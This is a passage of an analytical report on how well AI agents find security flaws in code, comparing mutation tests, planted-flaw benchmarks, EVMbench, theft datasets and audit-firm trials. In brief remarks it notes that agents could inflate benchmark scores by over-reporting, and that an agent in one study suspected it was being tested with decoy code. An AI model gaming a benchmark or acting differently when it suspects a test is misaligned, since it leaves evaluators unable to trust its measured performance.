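René Just and colleagues examined this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 real faults from five Java programs. Test suites that caught more mutants, which are copies of a program with small mechanical changes, also tended to catch more real faults, even when the suites ran the same amount of code. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants of common kinds. The other 27% had no such link, in some cases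 because the usual mechanical changes don't produce similar faults.

For *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Joshua Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on programs containing artificial bugs. The fuzzers found many of these, but none of the 50 or so known real bugs in the same programs. Newer injection methods made the artificial bugs harder to find, though still easier than the real ones. This seems to be partly because the artificial bugs were closer to the paths that fuzzers explore first.

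These results are compatible. Just and colleagues asked whether test suites that do better on mutants also do better on real faults. Scores on mutants can rank suites correctly while overstating how good they all are. Similarly, planted flaws might show which of two AI auditors is better without showing how many real flaws either would find.

The hardware test can't show whether performance on mutants ranks reviewers correctly, because most of the models missed so few flaws. o4-mini missed three real bugs and no mutants, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than o4-mini on real bugs and worse on mutants. Differences of one to three flaws could easily be chance. Ranking the models by overall accuracy gives nearly the same order in both conditions, but half of each accuracy score comes from the same correct designs.

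### Comparisons between unmatched sets

Comparisons are harder to interpret when the planted and real flaws are in different code. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites earlier work in which models were on average 10.5% more accurate on synthetic sets of flaws than on sets from real software. Korda and Evron, who work at the security firm Knostic, use this result to argue for judging their own AI auditor by its new discoveries instead of by benchmarks.

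The figure is consistent with planted flaws being easier to find, but the two kinds of dataset also differ in other ways. Korda and Evron cite a finding that between 20% and 71% of the labels in commonly used vulnerability datasets were wrong. A model loses a point when it correctly classifies safe code that is mislabeled as vulnerable, so bad labels alone could explain part of the gap.

For repair, by contrast, models can do better on real flaws than on artificial ones. Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, asked 14 older models to fix 15 real flaws in Java code and 41 artificial variants of them. A small language model made the variants by altering code in which developers had already fixed the flaw. The researchers kept only the variants that failed the same tests with the same error messages as the original flaw,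 about 4% of the candidates. Eight of the 15 real flaws (53%) were fixed by at least one model, compared with 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%).

This doesn't show that the artificial flaws were harder. Three of the 15 real flaws supplied 23 of the 41 variants, and no model fixed those three in their real form either. They make up a fifth of the real score but, through their variants, more than half of the artificial score. The models may also have memorized some published fixes. All 14 reproduced the exact two lines of the official fix for a real flaw in an encryption library that let an attacker tamper with encrypted messages. The models were also told that each function contained a flaw, and the task included fixing it as well as finding it.

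### When the host code has flaws of its own

Error seeding assumes that the program already has real flaws, since the aim is to count them. Many AI benchmarks instead plant flaws in code presumed clean and score every other finding as a false alarm.

In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation in their own test. They took 1,000 files in each of four programming languages from GitHub and had a language model rewrite each file to contain one, three, five or nine kinds of flaw. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and the model that had planted the flaws, then had to list the kinds of flaw in each file.

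Flaws that the original developers left should have lowered the measured precision, but the results show little sign of this. Precision is above 98% in all but three of 80 conditions, so the models almost never named a kind of flaw that the tester hadn't asked for. They could choose from 25 kinds, and the files were long pieces of ordinary public code, so it would be surprising if the files had no flaws of their own and the models also raised almost no false alarms. The scoring may have dropped the extra answers, but the paper doesn't say so.

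Recall in C files fell sharply as the number of planted flaws rose. Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the planted kinds of flaw when there was one per file and 46% when there were nine. Pushkar and colleagues conclude that models stop after finding a few flaws. If so, planting many flaws to get better statistics also changes the detection rate being measured. In Python, however, the same model's recall rose from 51% to 59%.

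A simpler possible explanation for the drop is that the model planting the flaws didn't plant all of them. The paper describes no check for this. If the model was asked to put nine kinds of flaw into one file and managed only six, a reviewer that found all six would score 67%. There is also reason for some caution about the tables, because the Python figures for one model, Mistral Small 3.2, match its C figures to the last digit in every row.

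### Signs that someone planted the flaw

Planting a flaw can leave clues to the answer. Korda and Evron point out that the file names in the Juliet Test Suite, a set of more than 80,000 artificial test cases, include the type of flaw. A model can therefore get the right answer without reading the code, much as it could with SolidiFI's function names.

Removing the names can leave other signs that a flaw was planted. Pushkar and colleagues told their planting model to make subtle changes and leave no revealing comments, but they warn that a sudden change of style could still expose a flaw. A model that rewrites one function may name variables or handle errors differently from the surrounding code. The reviewer might then examine that function more closely than it would if the original developer had made the mistake. OpenAI's check for such signs in its planted bugs was inconclusive.

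*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which an agent openly suspected that some inserted code was a decoy but kept checking it. In the same study, warning the agent about decoys lowered the number of flaws it found in untouched code. The inserted code was harmless, so the study doesn't measure how well agents recognize planted flaws, but it does suggest that an agent that knows it is being tested might search differently from one doing an ordinary audit.

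### Which kinds of flaw the tester plants

A single recall figure also depends on the mix of flaws. Return to the reviewer who found 16 of 20 planted flaws and 12 real ones. Suppose the code is a smart contract, and the planted flaws were 15 missing permission checks, all of which the reviewer found, and 5 rounding errors, of which the reviewer found one. Suppose also that 10 of the 12 real finds were permission flaws and 2 were rounding errors. Applying the formula to each kind separately gives:

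```
permission flaws = 10 × 15 / 15 = 10
rounding errors  =  2 ×  5 /  1 = 10
```

The total is now 20 real flaws instead of 15, and all 8 missed ones are rounding errors. For this reason, statisticians developed versions of error seeding that handle each kind of flaw separately. But the method needs enough planted flaws of each kind, and a rate based on one out of five is very uncertain.

The hardware results show the same effect. Across all 50 mutants, the twelve models had 10 misses in 600 attempts. Six of those came from swapping the two branches of a conditional, a change the models missed 5% of the time. They never missed a swapped logical operator. If Mahmud had used only branch swaps, the mutants would have seemed nearly as hard as the real bugs. Only ten designs had swapped branches, so the difference could be luck, but it shows how much the choice of mutants can matter.

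In practice, testers plant flaws that are easy to plant. Pushkar and colleagues used a public list of 25 common weaknesses and acknowledge that it leaves out logic flaws specific to an application. A generic list can't supply flaws like a missing constraint in one zkVM instruction, or a remainder that goes to the wrong party in a vault, because they depend on what the program is supposed to do.

### Attempts to make planted flaws realistic

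One way to plant a flaw is to recreate a real one in another program. *GraftyVul* (Ram, Horner and colleagues, 2026) does this with a team of AI agents. Two of the researchers work at Nullify, a security vendor, which supplied flaws that scanners had found in its clients' code. One agent plans how to add a feature with the same weakness to a working program, and another writes it. A third must write an exploit that retrieves or changes a hidden secret. The exploit must fail on the original program and succeed on the altered one, and the program's own tests must still pass. Finally, an agent compares the result with the real flaw.

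Of 1,361 completed attempts, 301 passed all these automatic checks. Human reviewers then rejected 89 of the 301 because the agent that wrote the flaw had found the secret and copied it into the new feature, where the demonstration could read it. The automatic checks had missed this, so human inspection was clearly necessary. The remaining 212 flaws cover 23 types and five languages, and the computing cost was under $20 per flaw kept.

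To test how faithful the copies were, Ram and colleagues asked three people to match each of 42 new flaws to one of ten originals. They were right 59.5% of the time, against 10% for guessing, which shows that the copies often kept the original's mechanism. But error seeding requires a copy to be as hard for a reviewer to spot as its original, and the test didn't measure that. Nullify used the set to test its tool for fixing flaws, and the paper reports no recall figure for an AI auditor. Since the originals came from scanners, the set also lacks flaws that scanners can't detect.

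In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether planted bugs look realistic. They had an agent put bugs into programs that train machine-learning models, and other agents then tried to repair them. A judge model gave nearly half of the bugs 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism. A human expert looked at 30 and thought 27 could plausibly occur in production code.

The agents were least likely to fix the bugs that the judge rated most realistic. This agrees with the hardware result, where accidental bugs were harder than mechanical ones, but it is weaker evidence, since the judge may have rated a bug as realistic partly because it was hard to see. The realistic bugs tended to be poor but defensible choices, such as throwing away too much training data, and they caused no error message. Some of the injected code also came with comments justifying the change, which might make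 a reviewer either more or less suspicious.

### Why testers still plant flaws

Planted flaws have known answers, provided someone checks that each one is a real flaw. Wu and colleagues put each bug into the clean program by itself, measured whether the program got worse, and left edits that had no effect out of the grading. A similar check would have shown whether asking for nine flaws in *Beyond Single Bugs* really produced nine. Soundness bugs are harder to check this way, because the program still gives honest users the right answers.

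New flaws also avoid most of the contamination that affects published ones. But when the host program is public, such as a well-known library, a model that remembers the original code could notice the change without understanding why it is dangerous. A firm that plants flaws in its own private code avoids this problem and measures recall on the code it cares about.

Testers can also choose how hard the test is. Wu and colleagues made versions of the same 22 tasks with 1, 5, 10 and roughly 50 bugs. The best model fully repaired 95% of the one-bug programs, but the best result on the 50-bug programs was 9%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because a model had to fix every bug to get credit. A model that fixes each bug 90% of the time, independently, would fully repair 35% of programs with ten bugs. Adding bugs therefore makes the task longer but doesn't necessarily make any bug subtler.

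When someone is choosing an AI auditor, a failed test with planted flaws is more informative than a passed one, at least when the flaws are simple. If the auditor misses obvious rounding errors that a tester put into a vault, its failure to report any in a real vault is very weak evidence that there are none. An auditor that finds all the planted errors may still miss real ones. Failure is less informative when the tester has deliberately chosen hard flaws, as OpenAI's contractors did when they kept bugs that an AI critic had missed, because an auditor could fail that kind of test and still catch most of the mistakes that developers usually make.

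## Tests on flaws already found in audits and thefts

Testers can take real flaws from public audit reports and accounts of past thefts. They give an agent the code as it stood before the fix, without the report or account, and have the agent audit it. The agent usually has no open internet access, so it can't look up the answer. A judge model or a program then checks whether the agent found the known flaw. The score is the agent's recall, the share of known flaws it finds.

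Contamination is the main problem with these tests. Another is that audit reports list only flaws that humans found, while a developer who is also paying for a human audit mostly needs an AI auditor to catch what the humans would miss. Thefts can provide examples of missed flaws when the contract had passed an audit.

### EVMbench and a larger rerun

In February 2026, OpenAI released EVMbench with the investment firm Paradigm and the audit firm OtterSec. EVM stands for Ethereum Virtual Machine, the system that runs Ethereum's smart contracts. The test contains 120 flaws from 40 code repositories, mostly from Code4rena, which runs contests where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code. Agents can try to find the flaws, fix them, or exploit them on a private blockchain. OpenAI and its partners tried 14 configurations, each a model with a particular scaffold and settings.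 The best found 45.6% of the flaws.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reran the detection task with 26 configurations, using the same code and judge model. Zhou works at BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, and Peng was an intern there, so they have some interest in the paper's conclusion that human auditors are still needed. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, found 57 of the 120 flaws (47.5%), and the runner-up found 37.5%. Fifteen of the 26 configurations scored between 23.3% and 29.2%, a difference of only seven flaws.

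OpenAI had mostly tested each model in its own developer's scaffold, so a good score could have come from either. Peng and colleagues ran three models both in the developer's scaffold (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI) and in OpenCode, an open-source alternative:

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 29.2% |
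| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 27.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 21.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra-high effort | 25.0% | 23.3% |

The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it responds. OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons, by up to 5 points. That was enough to move GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort from 21st place to joint 11th.

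Most configurations ran only once, though, and the results look noisy. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex did best at low effort and worst at medium effort, and chance seems the simplest explanation. The evidence that OpenCode is the better scaffold is also weak, because if each scaffold were equally likely to win each comparison, OpenCode would still win at least five of six about 11% of the time. The table is a good reason to distrust any ranking of models that depends on a gap of a few points.

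### How reliable the judge model was

EVMbench uses GPT-5 to decide whether an agent's report contains each listed flaw. To test this judge, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the correct answers into three sets of 120 reports. Reports in the first set had small changes but still identified the right flaw, so the judge should accept them. In the second set, the changes made the answers wrong. Reports in the third set were also wrong but opened with a claim that the findings matched. The researchers also tried two newer judges on the same reports.

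All three judges accepted every correct report. GPT-5 also accepted 3 of the 120 wrong reports (2.5%), and 4 of the 120 that came with a false claim of a match. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex each accepted one wrong report in each set. The paper highlights these newer judges' 99.2% accuracy, but GPT-5 did the actual scoring.

An error rate of 2.5% would hardly change the results. If an agent found 48 of the 120 flaws and wrote something similar but wrong about each of the other 72, the judge would wrongly credit it with about two of these, raising its measured recall from 40% to 41.5%.

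Real reports, however, are probably harder to judge than the ones in this check, which were copies of the right answer edited to either stay correct or contain a deliberate error. An agent might name the right function but give the wrong reason, or notice a problem without seeing what an attacker could do with it, as Trail of Bits did with Balancer's rounding in 2021. The paper doesn't compare the judges with human graders on such cases.

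The judge also checks only for flaws on the list, so an agent's score is unaffected by false reports or by real flaws that the human auditors missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that agents could score well by over-reporting. Some firms selling AI auditors claim much higher recall on EVMbench than any result above, but without a count of false alarms, which some other benchmarks include, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from longer reports. A firm could also raise its recall by pooling several runs or by adjusting its tool until it did well on the published answers.

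### Leaked answers and wrong answers

OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, reviewed EVMbench two weeks after its release. Its first objection was contamination. EVMbench cuts off web access during the test, and its files include a marker string so that developers can keep them out of future training data. Neither measure helps if a model has already learned from the original audit reports. According to OpenZeppelin, Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on data up to May 2025 and GPT-5.2 on data up to August 2025, while most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 repositories predate August 2025.

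The models could therefore have seen the answers, but neither review shows that any model remembered them. Still, five days after releasing EVMbench, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that it was giving up that popular software engineering benchmark because of the same concern about training leakage, and because of flawed tests.

To reduce the risk from contamination, OpenZeppelin focused on the audits dated after August 2025. It concluded that four flaws from those audits, all listed as high severity, can't be exploited. According to one entry, a subtraction could go below zero and wrap around to a huge number, letting an attacker drain deposits. But the contract uses a version of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, that cancels any transaction where this happens. According to another entry, someone could reuse a signed payment voucher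 on a second network, but the signature covers the network's identity, so the second network would reject it.

Entries like these lower the score of an agent that understands the code correctly and raise the score of one that makes the same mistake. Four wrong entries would limit a perfect auditor to 116 out of 120, or 96.7%. They would affect the agents in the rerun much less. If Claude Opus 4.6 missed all four, removing them would raise its recall from 47.5% to 49.1%. In Mahmud's hardware test, bad labels nearly doubled the miss rate because the models missed so few real bugs. On EVMbench, the agents miss so many real flaws that a few bad entries barely change the miss rate.

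The test may have more than four bad entries. OpenZeppelin checked only a subset of it, and four is a lot if only about four repositories are recent enough to have been in that subset. But all four are in code from one project, Tempo, and the rest of the list may be cleaner.

### Thefts that happened after the models came out

Peng and colleagues also built a test that no model could have seen in training. They collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, by which time developers had released or were just releasing the models. They chose only cases in which a single logic flaw was to blame, the source code was available or could be reconstructed, and they could reproduce the attack. Eight configurations then tried to find the flaws, with GPT-5 again as the judge. Some runs failed or timed out, so the totals vary. The table compares the results with the same configurations' scores on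 EVMbench, taking the Codex CLI figures for GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Agent | EVMbench flaws found | EVMbench repositories with at least one flaw found | Later thefts detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 30 of 40 (75%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 19 of 40 (48%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 24 of 40 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 27.5% | 23 of 40 (58%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
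| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra-high effort | 25.0% | 22 of 40 (55%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 21.7% | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 19 of 40 (48%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 30 of 39 (77%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Seven of the eight did better on the thefts than on EVMbench, which is the opposite of what would be expected from contamination. But the two sets differ in other ways that could easily hide its effect.

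Each theft has one flaw, while an EVMbench repository has three on average. An agent that finds the most obvious flaw and then stops would get full marks on a theft but only a third on a typical repository. The middle column adjusts for this by counting the repositories in which the agent found at least one listed flaw. For six of the eight agents, the share of thefts detected is 3 to 10 percentage points below that figure. This comparison is also imperfect, because a repository with three flaws gives the agent three chances to find one.

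The flaws also differ in kind. Thieves may prefer easy targets, and six of the 22 thefts exploited simple mistakes within a single function, which at least seven of the eight agents caught. A contest list can include subtle flaws that few competing auditors noticed. Choosing only thefts with a single, reproducible flaw probably also made that set easier. Contamination may still have raised the EVMbench scores.

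The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because there were so few cases. A score of 13 out of 20 is consistent with a long-run recall anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

Peng and colleagues argue that the rankings are unstable, and Gemini's fall from second place to last among these eight configurations supports this. Their example of GLM-5 rising from 25th to 7th is weaker, because the first ranking had 26 configurations and the second had 8, so GLM-5 was second from last in both. The six configurations other than Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort are in the same order on both tests.

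### What the agents missed

No configuration found either of the flaws listed for Sequence, a smart-contract wallet that has to decide whether a set of signatures authorizes a transaction. One flaw let someone bypass a check called the checkpointer by chaining signatures together. The other let someone reuse part of a signature when a session made several calls. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, covered "Checkpointer and Chained Signatures" in its report and marked it secure. Leaving it out would have been less harmful, because marking it secure gave developers a specific reason not to look there.

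Twenty-five of the 26 configurations missed a flaw in Coinbase's wallet. The wallet can exist on several blockchains, with a separate list of owners on each. A signed instruction to remove an owner identified that owner by position in the list. Anyone could replay the instruction on another chain, where the same position might belong to someone else. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw and recommended naming the owner instead of the position, which was the actual fix.

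All 26 configurations also missed that the code of Abracadabra, a lending project, rounded in the wrong direction, as in the vault example. Only four found any of the three other flaws in the same repository, which involved prices that an attacker could manipulate and a lopsided starting balance. All 26 did find the flaw in a project called Canto. Peng and colleagues say that the easiest tasks involved well-known mistakes, such as a missing permission check, and that the hardest involved subtle rounding or rules specific to one project.

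The thefts show a similar pattern. All eight agents missed four of the 22, and another five were each caught by only one agent. These mostly depended on how several contracts interact, or on assumptions built into one contract about another. In one case, a function that only a particular trading pool should call didn't check who was calling it, so anyone could use it to take tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 reported the missing check, while GLM-5 reported only other supposed problems.

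Together, the eight agents caught 18 of the 22 thefts (82%), while the best single agent caught 65% of the cases it completed. Running several models therefore seems useful, although someone would have to sort through eight sets of false alarms.

A report of no flaws from one of these agents is therefore good evidence that a contract has no missing permission checks, but very weak evidence that it has no rounding errors or flaws in handling signatures that pass through several contracts.

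### 541 thefts with a stricter score

In June 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Ohio State University and the University of Washington released a larger test, *CyberChainBench*. It includes 541 attacks from 2020 to 2026, drawn from a community archive of reproduced exploits. The agent receives a contract's address and a point in the blockchain's history, and has to fetch the code itself. About a fifth of the cases have no public source code, and in those cases the agent has to work from decompiled machine code.

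The agent must name the function that needs fixing and choose one of five types of flaw. A program, not a judge model, scores the answers and gives a point only if both are right. The best of ten configurations, GPT-5.5 in Codex, scored 37.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's scaffold scored 37.2%, which is hard to reconcile with its last place on Peng's 22 thefts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.8%, and the weakest model scored under 5%.

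An agent gets no credit under this score if it finds the right function and explains a rounding error but labels the flaw "price manipulation" instead of "accounting error", which was the most common confusion. GPT-5.5 named the right function in 50.8% of cases and the right type in 56.4%, but got both right in only 37.5%. Assigning the labels took some judgment, and Huang and colleagues corrected 141 inconsistencies by hand after an AI agent drafted them.

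The agent gives only one answer per case, so it can't raise its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious. The 37.5% score is therefore harder to inflate than an EVMbench score. But unlike a real auditor, the agent knows that the contract has a flaw. Every contract in the set is flawed, so the test can't measure how often an agent would call a safe contract flawed.

CyberChainBench also gives better evidence about contamination than the comparison between EVMbench and the later thefts, because its old and new cases have the same format and scoring. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.3% on the 455 attacks from before 2025 and 20.9% on the 86 from 2025 onwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.1% and 26.7% on the same two groups. Most of the cases are older, so the overall scores probably overstate how well the models would do on new code.

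Newer attacks might involve harder flaws, though results on the exploit task are some evidence against this. In that task, agents were given the type of flaw and the function containing it, and had to write a working attack. Their scores fell by only 2 to 6 points on the newer cases, and should have fallen further if the newer contracts were much harder in general. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included text about the older attacks, which helps more with naming a flaw than with writing new code. This seems plausible, but the newer flaws could still be harder to spot without being harder to exploit.

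The effect could be larger than these figures suggest. According to the paper, the cases from 2025 onwards postdate the training data of every model tested. That conflicts with OpenZeppelin's training-data dates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which were both in the test. If those dates are right, some models' training data may also have included reports of thefts from early 2025, which would have raised their scores on the supposedly unseen cases.

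### Finding the rule or finding the violation

An agent can miss a flaw because it doesn't know what the code is supposed to do, or because it knows but doesn't notice that the code does something else. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) describes an experiment that helps distinguish these two causes. The experiment concerns logic bugs, in which a program breaks an invariant (a rule it should always obey), often without crashing. For the vault, one invariant would be that a withdrawal must never cost fewer shares than it is worth.

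Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that Anthropic tested its own models on 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database software SQLite, eight in a library for PNG images and four in two compression tools, so none of the code was cryptographic. In the blind condition, the model received only the source code from before the fix. In the informed condition, it also received the invariant that the code violated.

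The model then submitted up to 1,000 inputs per run meant to trigger the bug. A grading program ran each input through the old code and the fixed code, and counted the bug as found if the results differed. This removes the need for a judge model. For an under-constrained circuit, the grader would also need a way to submit a dishonest prover's values.

Claude Mythos 5 tried four methods. In agentic code review, it read the code and tested suspected bugs. In an informal correctness proof, it tried to argue that the code always obeys the rule, and any step that failed pointed to a possible bug. The other two methods combined the model with conventional tools, one with fuzzing and the other with symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what inputs would lead a program to a given state.

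| Method | Source code only | Source code and violated rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Neither fuzzing nor symbolic execution found any bugs in the blind condition. With the rule, fuzzing found one. In the symbolic execution trial, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two. So the simplest methods worked best, at least for this kind of bug.

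The model almost always found the violation once it knew the rule, so the main difficulty was working out which rule mattered. EVMbench's original results suggest the same. Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the flaws when it knew which mechanism was broken. They still dispute EVMbench's conclusion that discovery is the main obstacle for an attacker, because none of their agents carried out a profitable attack in 110 attempts across the 22 thefts. An auditor, however, can report a flaw without being able to exploit it.

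Developers could write down the rules that their code should obey and give them to the auditor agent, but this would probably help less than the table suggests. The informed condition gave the model the one rule that the code broke, so the model also knew roughly where to look. A real specification might list fifty rules, all of which the code may obey. Anthropic's result doesn't show how many of the 21 bugs the model would find with a list like that, which would be useful to test.

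The blind figures also slightly overstate performance, because each method had three runs per bug and a bug counted if any run found it. If code review had the same chance of finding every bug, 11 out of 21 over three runs would mean a recall of only about 22% in a single run. In practice some bugs are easier than others, so the single-run figure is somewhere between 22% and 52%. The scoring also didn't penalize wrong guesses, and the model could make thousands of them.

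According to Pogorelec, Anthropic ran a blind code review of image and compression software with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Peng's rerun of EVMbench also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The EVMbench percentages from early 2026 therefore probably understate what the best models could do by December, but bug counts from image and compression software can't be used to estimate by how much.

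Contamination could explain part of this rise, since newer models usually have more recent training data and some of the bugs became public as late as 2026. To check for this, Anthropic asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. This test can expose a model that has memorized a description of a bug. It is less reliable at detecting a model that can't recall the bug when asked but flags the code when shown it because its training data described the fix.

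The same experiment also produced evidence that doesn't depend on this check. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the runs found 316 bugs besides the 21 on the list. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to developers. A model is unlikely to have learned about those 127 from a public write-up.

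## AI agents set against completed human audits

EVMbench gives an agent no credit for a real flaw that the human auditors missed. An audit firm can instead test agents on its own finished audits, because its staff can check any extra flaws the agents report. Dedaub, which audits smart contracts, did this with eight of its past audits, and Mansouri reported the results in *AI Smart Contract Audit* (November 2026). Dedaub sells human audits, so it has an interest in his conclusion that AI agents can't yet replace them.

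Six of the audits covered Solidity contracts. One covered code in Move, a language used on the Sui blockchain, and one covered code for the TON blockchain. The projects ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 12,000, and each had taken two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days. The reports listed 61 serious flaws, meaning those rated critical, high or medium.

The agents received the code without the human reports or any hints. The simplest setup was a flagship model with one short prompt. The intermediate setups were models with checklists, and public tools in which a model sorts the output of conventional scanners. The most elaborate were in-house pipelines that map the project, search for flaws in parallel and try to prove each one before reporting it. Mansouri calls these pipelines "audit factories". A judge model matched the agents' findings to the human reports. Dedaub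 ran the experiment in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models.

### What the agents found

In the autumn run, the median setup found 45% of the serious flaws in the six Solidity audits, up from 23% in June. All the agents together found 73%, up from 59%. The table covers all eight audits and shows how many flaws at least one agent found. Mansouri gives every row except TON, which is calculated by subtraction, assuming all his totals come from the autumn run.

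| Serious flaws | In the human reports | Found by at least one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| High | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Medium | 39 | 15 (38%) |
| Solidity (six audits) | 22 | 16 (73%) |
| Move (one audit) | 28 | 9 (32%) |
| TON (one audit) | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| All | 61 | 32 (52%) |

Mansouri concludes that agents catch the loud flaws and miss the subtle ones. He says the medium-severity flaws they miss tend to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. But the agents may have done badly on medium flaws partly because so many of those flaws were in Move. The Move audit accounts for 19 of the 29 flaws that no agent found, and at least 14 of those 19 must be medium, because the agents missed only five critical and high flaws in total. In June, agents had found only 3 of the 28 Move flaws, and Mansouri suggests that the newer models had more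 training on such languages.

An earlier test also found a higher detection rate for severe flaws. Nethermind (2025), another audit firm, ran its tool AuditAgent on 29 projects after its auditors had finished with them. The tool found 30% of all the auditors' findings, but 42% of the critical flaws and 43% of the high-severity ones. The projects were small, averaging 725 lines of code, and Nethermind was testing its own product.

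### One agent's recall and the pool's

A developer who runs a typical setup once can expect to find about 45% of the flaws. The 73%, like the AI Cyber Challenge's 86%, counts a flaw as found if any agent reported it. To reach 73%, the developer would have to run every setup in the study and sort through all the reports.

Pooled recall never falls when a tester adds agents, even bad ones, so pooled figures from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies used similar numbers of agents.

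Most of the agents must have been finding the same flaws, because Dedaub's whole collection found only 73% of them. Two agents that each find 45% would together find about 70% (1 − 0.55 × 0.55) if their misses were unrelated. A third or fourth agent would therefore probably add much less than the second.

The median setup went from finding about 5 of the 22 flaws to about 10, while the pooled setups went from 13 to 16. At least part of the improvement seems to come from individual agents finding flaws that some agent could already find in June.

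Twenty-two flaws is a small sample. An agent that finds 10 of them could have a long-run recall anywhere from about 24% to 68%, and even that range assumes that the six projects are typical. Dedaub also ran each agent only once, and some might have found quite different flaws on a second run. zkSecurity's *zkao*, a product announcement from February 2026, calls a single scan "a coin flip" and cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model found a known flaw in Linux in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 57% chance of finding the flaw, and fifty runs would have a 98% chance. zkSecurity sells repeated scans, but the arithmetic is right, provided that someone recognizes the correct report among the others.

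Contamination could have raised the scores as well. Dedaub publishes audit reports on its website, and all eight audits were old. If it published any of the reports from these audits, the newer models' training data may have included them.

### Are elaborate pipelines worth the money?

Dedaub's most expensive pipeline scored highest. It cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt to a flagship model. On the Solidity audits, the best purpose-built agent and the plain model compared as follows:

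| | Plain model | Best purpose-built agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 | 23% | 40% |
| Autumn 2026 | 45% | 60% |

A plain prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra in the autumn beat the best pipeline from June. Mansouri says that the gap between plain models and pipelines is closing, but that pipelines are still worth building. The best pipeline's lead shrank from 17 points to 15, but two points is less than half of one flaw out of 22. As a share of what the plain model missed, the lead grew slightly, from 22% in June (17 of 77 points) to 27% in the autumn (15 of 55), so the evidence for a closing gap is weak. The autumn comparison may also be uneven, because Dedaub had rerun its heaviest pipeline on only four of the six Solidity audits. If the 60% comes from that pipeline, the other two audits could easily change it.

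A developer could run the plain prompt 34 to 58 times for the price of one pipeline run. Some of the pipeline's advantage may come from searching more, and a comparison with that many pooled runs would show whether it still wins. The prices leave out the time people spend checking the findings. Even so, $756 is very little compared with the cost of several auditors working for weeks, so a developer with much money at stake has little reason to choose the cheaper plain prompt.

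### What the human auditors had missed

Dedaub examined each agent's ten most severe findings in each audit and manually reviewed those rated medium or above. On average, about 4.5 of the ten were already in the human report and about 1.1 were serious flaws the auditors had missed. The agents had rated the rest low-severity or informational.

A low-severity finding can be true, and an informational one may be a fair comment on the code, so the split between 5.6 and 4.4 does not separate correct findings from false alarms. Over eight audits, the 4.5 matches come to about 36 per agent, but all the agents together found only 32 serious flaws from the reports. Some matches must therefore have been to minor items, unless an agent reported the same flaw several times.

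Across the eight projects, the agents found 16 serious flaws that were missing from the human reports. Two were high severity, 14 were medium, and none were critical. The human auditors had found 61 of the 77 serious flaws now known, so their recall was at most 79%.

The error-seeding formula gives a rough idea of how many flaws both sides missed, with the auditors' 61 flaws playing the role of the planted ones. The agents found 32 of the 61. If they were equally good at finding the flaws that the auditors had missed, the total number of those is:

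```
missed by auditors = 16 × 61 / 32 = 30.5
```

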